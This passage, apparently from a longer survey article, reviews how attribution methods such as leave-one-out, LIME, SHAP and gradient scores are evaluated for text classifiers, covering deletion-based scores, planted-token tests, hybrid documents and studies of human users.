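It is tempting to compare two classifiers by these scores and call the one with the higher score easier to explain. Edin and colleagues show with two linear models why this fails. Each takes four inputs that are all equal to 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4.$$

The correct importance scores are the weights. Removing the inputs of $f_1$ from most to least important lowers the output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for an AOPC of 0.75. For $f_2$ the cumulative drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, for an AOPC of 0.90. Both rankings are perfect, and $f_2$ gets the higher AOPC only because it concentrates more weight on one input.

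They propose rescaling the score by the lowest and highest values that any order of deletion could reach for that model and text:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}.$$

Both linear models then score 1. In Toy A, LIME's order also scores 1, and LOO with random tie-breaking averages 0.33. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order, which is feasible only for very short texts. Edin and colleagues therefore also use a beam search to approximate them. With BERT, the beam search took about ten minutes for a 512-token text.

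On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for one BERT classifier, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Rescaling often changed which classifier scored highest, but it mostly preserved the order of methods within one classifier, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.99. It can't change the order of methods on a single text, but it can change their order when scores are averaged over texts, because it gives the texts different weights.

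Crothers and colleagues found a similar problem with a test that masks the top words until the label changes. The test's score, fidelity, is higher when fewer words have to be masked. BERT and RoBERTa were almost equally good at detecting toxic Wikipedia comments, with F1 scores of 90.3% and 90.7%, but their fidelity scores were 30.4 and 11.8. RoBERTa's label never changed for 86% of the comments, however many words the test masked, compared with 9% for BERT.

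About 91% of the comments were harmless, and masking words in a harmless comment is unlikely to make it toxic. RoBERTa's low score could therefore reflect good behaviour. Crothers and colleagues suggest calling the measured property "sensitivity to iterative masking" instead of interpretability. They still accept such tests for comparing explanations of the same classifier.

The probability of the predicted label can rise again as more words are masked. In the example "The beautiful images and solemn words", masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.72, but masking two more words raised it to 0.95. A test based on how many words must be masked before the label changes would give this ranking the worst possible score, although its top three words had the largest effect.

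### Language models that generate text

Large language models such as Llama produce an answer one token at a time. Recent tests for them often avoid a fixed cut-off between important and unimportant words. In the tests that Huang and Chan examine, each token's importance score is scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and used as the probability of keeping that token in the text. The tests then measure how much the model's probabilities for the next token change.

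They point out that this rewards a method for giving high scores to everything. Suppose one method scores three words 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04, and another scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Both rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps 1.1 words on average and the second keeps 1.6. The second will tend to look better on a sufficiency test simply because it keeps more of the text.

Huang and Chan's correction raises each method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a token equals a target $\pi$:

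$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. In the example, squaring the second method's scores gives exactly the first method's, so the two now get the same result. They repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0 to 1. With this correction, no method was best throughout on the sufficiency test, while a gradient method of their own did well on the comprehensiveness test.

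The correction accounts for the amount of text, but the model still receives damaged input because each random draw replaces the removed tokens with zero vectors. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, zero vectors disrupted BERT more than mask tokens did. LOO and LIME scores can also be negative, so anyone applying this test to them has to decide how to convert a negative score into a probability, and that choice could affect the result.

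### What a high score establishes

If a ranking clearly beats random rankings on the same classifier, its top words affect the output more than most others under that removal rule. This is useful evidence, especially for methods that don't work by deletion, but it is weaker for LOO, which has already measured the effect of deleting the top word, the first step of the test. A low score is ambiguous because even a correct ranking can score low if words are redundant or the classifier's output barely changes when words are deleted.

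The deletion curve also depends only on the order of the words, so a perfect AOPC doesn't show whether the individual word scores have the right size or sign. In Toy B, deleting "not" first takes the probability from 0.8 to 0.1 and then to 0.5, for an AOPC of 0.5, while deleting "bad" first gives 0.35. LOO and LIME both rank "not" first, so both get the highest possible AOPC. Yet LOO gives "bad" a score of +0.4 and LIME with its default settings gives it −0.06, so the two methods disagree about whether the word supports the label.

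## Tests where the right answer is known

Deletion tests can't show whether leave-one-out deletion (LOO) ranks words well, because the first deletion in the test was already used to compute the LOO scores. Researchers can avoid this circularity by comparing each method's ranking with words they already know the classifier uses, since this comparison requires no deletions.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows why a known answer helps. In one film review, "eastwood" ranks highest by gradient size but lowest by LIME and gradient × input. These results may be compatible, since gradient size has no sign, while LIME and gradient × input give signed scores, so their lowest-ranked word can have a large negative effect. But a developer who suspects that the classifier has learned to link actors' names with a label can't tell from these scores whether it has.

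### Classifiers that people can read

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees that classified reviews of books and DVDs. These classifiers used at most ten words for any prediction, so the researchers could list the words behind each one. LIME could return up to ten words, and its recall was the share of the listed words that it found. Its average recall was above 90% for both kinds of classifier on both sets of reviews.

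They compared it with three alternatives:

- **Random choice** picks ten words at random.
- **The Parzen-window method** approximates the whole classifier with a smooth function and picks the ten words with the steepest gradients.
- **Greedy deletion** removes the word that contributes most to the predicted label, and repeats this until the label changes or ten words are gone.

Greedy deletion did about as well as the Parzen-window method on logistic regression but much worse on decision trees, where removing one word often has no effect. Suppose a tree computes Toy A by checking for "superb" first, then for "wonderful" only if "superb" is missing. In "superb wonderful film", the tree uses only "superb", but deleting that word alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so greedy deletion won't favor it over the other words. LIME avoids this problem because it also deletes several words at once.

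This example also shows that the "right answer" can be ambiguous. A tree that checks for "wonderful" first gives the same output as the original tree for every text, but it uses "wonderful" instead of "superb" for this prediction. LIME depends only on the outputs, so it must give the same scores for both trees. LIME would still get full recall, because its list of ten can include both words.

Recall also doesn't measure how many irrelevant words a list contains or how the list is ordered. If a prediction used only three words, LIME could list seven irrelevant words without lowering its recall. LIME also had 15,000 samples per text, three times the package's default, while greedy deletion could lose recall because it stopped as soon as the label changed.

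*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) provides a stricter check, also with logistic regression. Each word's contribution to such a classifier is known, and Nguyen treats LOO's ranking as correct because it follows those contributions. The table gives the average fall in probability as each method's top ten words are removed one by one, with LOO's score as the target for LIME.

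| Ranking | Film reviews | Newsgroup messages |
|---|---|---|
| LOO (correct ranking) | 0.372 | 0.234 |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 0.369 | 0.213 |
| LIME, 500 samples | 0.317 | 0.186 |
| Random | 0.007 | 0.012 |

With 5,000 samples, LIME reached 99% of the target on film reviews and 91% on newsgroup messages. This is good evidence that LIME works when a classifier adds up separate word effects, but the test can't show how well either method works when words interact.

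### Words planted in the training data

Nobody can list the words behind a neural network's prediction by reading its weights. Researchers can instead plant a cue in the training data and check that the network has learned it. Bastings and colleagues do this in five steps:

1. Copy some of the texts in a real dataset and insert artificial tokens at random positions in the copies.
2. Label each copy by a rule that depends only on the inserted tokens, whatever the rest of the text says.
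3. Train one network on the originals and copies together, and another on the originals alone.
4. Test both networks on new texts that contain the tokens. The first should follow the rule almost perfectly, and the second should do no better than guessing.
5. Score the words in these texts and see how many of the inserted tokens reach the top of the ranking.

The tests used three rules to assign labels. Under the *single token* rule, one token means label 0 and another means label 1. Under *token in context*, these tokens count only if a third token is also present. Under *ordered pair*, both label tokens are present and the one that comes first determines the label.

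The networks trained with the copies followed the rules on at least 99.7% of the new texts, while those trained without them were right 50% of the time. The table gives LIME's precision with 3,000 samples and an unknown token in place of each removed word. When a rule involves a single token, precision is how often LIME ranked that token first. For the other rules, it is the share of the two relevant tokens that LIME ranked in the top two.

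| Network and texts | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, short film reviews | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| LSTM, long film reviews | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| LSTM, Wikipedia comments | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| BERT, short film reviews | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| BERT, long film reviews | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| BERT, Wikipedia comments | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

LIME nearly always found a single planted token, but its results for two tokens varied with the network and the texts. A precision of 0.59 means that it ranked both tokens in the top two for only 18% of the comments, assuming it always ranked at least one of them there. For BERT on long film reviews, a reader would have to read an average of 97 words down the ranking to find both tokens of the context rule.

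The gradient methods depended even more on the network, so a method's good result on one network is weak evidence of how well it will work on another. The size of the gradient had a precision of at least 0.87 in every test on BERT, but only about 0.5 for the two-token rules on the LSTM. Gradient × input found every single token for the LSTM, but at most 59% of them for BERT on any dataset.

LIME's settings also affected the results. For the context rule, deleting words instead of replacing them with an unknown token lowered precision from 0.88 to 0.63 for BERT on short reviews. For the LSTM on Wikipedia comments, the same change raised precision from 0.85 to 0.96.

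Redundancy between the planted tokens and the original wording probably doesn't explain the weaker results for two tokens. In some texts, both support the same label, so removing a token might change little. But Bastings and colleagues got very similar results when the planted label always contradicted the original one.

Another possibility is that the networks didn't always use both tokens. The reported accuracy checks use texts that contain either the complete rule or none of it, so a network that ignored the context token would still pass. The researchers discouraged this by adding lone tokens to some training texts without changing the labels, but the checks don't show whether it worked. If it sometimes failed, LIME's low ranking of the ignored token was correct in those cases.

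#### Forcing a network to use the cue

Planting a cue in ordinary data can fail if the network finds enough evidence elsewhere and ignores it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, prevent this by weakening the original evidence. With two labels, they keep each text's label with probability $r$, flip it otherwise, and then add a cue that matches the new label. A classifier that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most

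$$\max(r,\, 1-r).$$

At $r = 0.5$ the original words carry no information about the label, so any accuracy well above 50% has to come from the cue.

In one experiment, researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, so only the articles indicated the label. A network with attention then classified over 97% of the reviews correctly. The articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention. This may be because the network, like most of those Jain and Wallace tested, mixes information between words before it applies attention.

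These tests of LIME used only photographs of birds, with cues such as blur or a watermark. None of the five image methods, including LIME, consistently kept its scores inside the altered area. The methods often detected a watermark more easily when its presence determined the label than when its absence did. Deleting words has the same limit. If a spam filter is more likely to flag messages without a greeting, neither LOO nor LIME can score the missing greeting, because there is no word to remove.

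A trial run is recommended before anyone relies on an explanation. The developer trains a classifier that has to use a known feature, then checks that the chosen method finds it.

### When the evidence is spread out

Finding one planted token is much easier than ranking the words of an ordinary review. With only 100 samples, LIME found the planted token in 98% of short reviews for the LSTM. Burger and colleagues found LIME's rankings of ordinary film reviews especially unstable below about 4,000 samples. A token that alone determines the label has an effect large enough to rank first even when the estimate is noisy, but most real words have smaller effects that are closer in size.

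Nguyen found that, for a neural network, deleting words in LOO's order changed the label after an average of 6% of the words in a film review, but 27% in a newsgroup message. In a 200-word message, 27% is 54 words, so LIME's default list of ten words could be entirely correct and still leave out most of the evidence.

None of the three planted rules tests redundancy either. Researchers could test it by planting two tokens, either of which is enough to determine the label, as in Toy A.

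In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) use texts that can contain many relevant words. They shuffle the sentences of a test set, join them ten at a time into hybrid documents, and classify each one. A method scores a hit if its top word comes from an original document whose correct label matches the prediction. For example, if the classifier labels a hybrid as Middle East politics, the top word should come from a message posted to that newsgroup.

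In their other test, a network reads the start of a sentence and predicts whether the next verb will be singular or plural. A method scores a hit if it ranks the subject, the one decisive word, first. The table shows the range of hit rates across the networks tested.

| Method | Hybrid Yelp reviews | Hybrid newsgroup messages | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOO, word deleted | 0.61–0.87 | 0.54–0.82 | 0.79–0.81 |
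| LOO, zero vector | 0.61–0.84 | 0.60–0.82 | 0.85–0.91 |
| Deleting seven words at a time | 0.70–0.92 | 0.77–0.84 | 0.66–0.80 |
| LIMSSE | 0.91–0.94 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.62–0.67 |
| Random | 0.66–0.70 | 0.19–0.22 | 0.27 |

LIMSSE is a version of LIME that Poerner and colleagues designed for networks sensitive to word order. It runs the network on random passages of one to six consecutive words and fits a linear model to the outputs. The experiments did not include standard LIME.

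Leave-one-out deletion did worse than random on the Yelp reviews for a convolutional network (0.61 against 0.66). Redundancy among words is a likely reason, since deleting seven words at a time improved the results on almost every hybrid test.

The results reverse when one distant word decides the answer. LIMSSE's passages are often too short to contain both the subject and the point where the verb belongs, and it did about as well as always choosing the last word before the verb. LOO did much better, especially when it replaced the word with a zero vector instead of deleting it, perhaps because deletion disrupts the grammar more. To choose between the methods, a developer would therefore need to know what kind of evidence the classifier uses, which may be what they wanted to learn from the scores.

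The known answer is only approximate in these tests. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, so the top word may come from a positive review and still be a poor choice. In "few if any events in history", "few" is a reasonable clue that the verb will be plural, but the test counts only "events" as correct. Poerner and colleagues accept that this makes the absolute figures unreliable but argue that comparisons between methods remain valid.

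### Edits with a known effect

Researchers can also edit a text after training, rather than plant a cue beforehand, and check whether the scores change accordingly. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with features inside GPT-2 Small. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks one of the model's internal vectors into thousands of more interpretable features. A small classifier predicted sentiment from these features, and SHAP and gradient methods scored each feature's contribution.

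The test used pairs of sentences that differed by one edit. The edit either added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. A good method should give high scores to the features whose activity changed. SHAP's ROC-AUC was 0.79 for insertions but 0.52 for deletions, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

The deletions did affect the model, moving its preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word in the expected direction in 77% of cases. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect. Features that responded to the deleted word may also have become inactive, which would give a method little to score.

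They also found that SHAP and the two gradient methods often agreed, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but poorly matched the measured effects of changing the features. This supports the earlier warning that methods can share errors. However, the scores explained the small classifier, while the interventions measured GPT-2's choice of words, so part of the mismatch may come from comparing two different outputs. The experiment also did not include LOO or LIME.

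#### Scores that follow the prediction

In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for what they call explanatory inversion, where scores reflect the predicted label more than the words that led to it. They trained a small transformer to label a sentence positive if it contained "apple" or "banana", then inserted "peach" into 95% of the positive test sentences. "Peach" had no connection with the label during training, so a faithful method should give it almost no credit.

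Their inversion score combines two quantities. $R$ measures how closely changes in the word scores follow changes in the output, and $F$ measures whether high-scoring words change the output when masked:

$$\text{inversion} = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 + (1-F)^2}{2}}.$$

| Method | Inversion without "peach" | Inversion with "peach" |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 60.9% | 70.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 62.3% | 68.0% |
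| LIME | 58.0% | 58.5% |

The added word hardly affected LIME, which is encouraging. The high starting values are harder to interpret. LIME's 58% comes almost entirely from a low $F$, and $F$ is a kind of deletion test. A high $R$ isn't clearly a fault either, because a word's score should change when its effect on the output changes. LOO and LIME compute their scores entirely from outputs, so the scores follow the outputs by design.

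The test also assumes that "peach" has no effect on the classifier's output. The transformer was pretrained on language, so it might treat "peach" much like the other fruits. To check this, one could delete "peach" from the edited sentences and see whether the probability stays the same.

### People who use the scores

A ranking can contain the right words without helping anyone find a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people without machine-learning expertise to choose between two versions of the Christianity and atheism classifier. The original relied partly on words from message headers and the names of frequent posters. The researchers trained the other version after removing many such words.

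| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup messages | Accuracy on religious and atheist websites |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who looked only at the newsgroup accuracy would choose the wrong classifier. Participants instead saw explanations of six messages, with six words each, and most chose the classifier that did better on the websites. LIME helped more than greedy deletion, but greedy deletion also worked well. Participants chose correctly more often when an algorithm selected messages that together covered many important words than when the messages were random.

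In another experiment, participants marked words in LIME's explanations that the original classifier shouldn't use, and the researchers retrained it without them. After three rounds, which took each line of participants about 11 minutes in total, the classifiers did much better on the websites. When the algorithm chose the messages, participants removed about 200 words on average. The experiment shows that people can use LIME's output to improve a classifier. It didn't compare LIME with another scoring method, though, so a plain list of the classifier's most influential words might have worked as well.

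In the third experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by the snow in the background. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No control group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change could have come from a second look.

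#### Guessing what the classifier predicted

Nguyen tested understanding more directly by showing crowd workers a text with its top 10 or 20 words highlighted and asking them to guess which label a neural network had given it.

| Highlighted words | Correct guesses, film reviews | Correct guesses, newsgroup messages |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52% | 62% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 80% | 74% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 85% | 76% |
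| LOO | 87% | 74% |
| Gradient | 85% | 79% |

Workers could also guess the correct label by reading the text, so the network's mistakes are more informative. When the network had wrongly classified a film review as negative, workers guessed its answer 36% of the time with ten random words highlighted, 78% with LOO's top ten words and 75% with LIME's.

Some faithful explanations still misled the workers. The network had learned to associate "quentin" and "clint" with positive reviews, and most workers guessed its prediction wrongly when these names were among the highlighted words. In a message from the atheism group, the network relied on "seminary", "thanks" and "proofs", which were all more common in the Christianity group. Deleting the top words soon changed the network's prediction, so the ranking did well on a deletion test, but the workers wrongly guessed that the network had predicted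 "atheism".

Deletion tests therefore only weakly predicted whether people understood an explanation. On film reviews, the correlation between the average fall in probability and the workers' accuracy ranged from 0.15 to 0.37, depending on the label and whether the network was right. For one group of correctly classified newsgroup messages, the correlation was −0.16.

#### Looking for an unknown cue

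Headers and snow are easy to recognise as bad evidence once an explanation points to them. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied what happens when users don't know what to look for. The researchers trained image classifiers to rely on a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people, half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to use explanations to decide whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use.

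The researchers warned one group about possible false cues and told the other nothing. None of the three kinds of explanation helped the uninformed group detect that a classifier relied on such a cue. In the warned group, only one kind helped, and only for visible cues. That kind measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown cues.

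Adebayo and colleagues also found that some explanations highlighted the cue even when the classifier didn't rely on it, so a user looking for a suspected fault could wrongly conclude that the classifier had it.

The study didn't test LOO or LIME, and a word is usually easier to notice than a slight blur. But its comparison of inputs with and without the cue applies equally to text. If a spam filter relies on a phrase that appears in one message out of a thousand, even a perfect ranking of the words in the other 999 won't reveal it. Someone who checked 100 random messages would have about a 10% chance of seeing the phrase, and would then have to recognise it as a fault.
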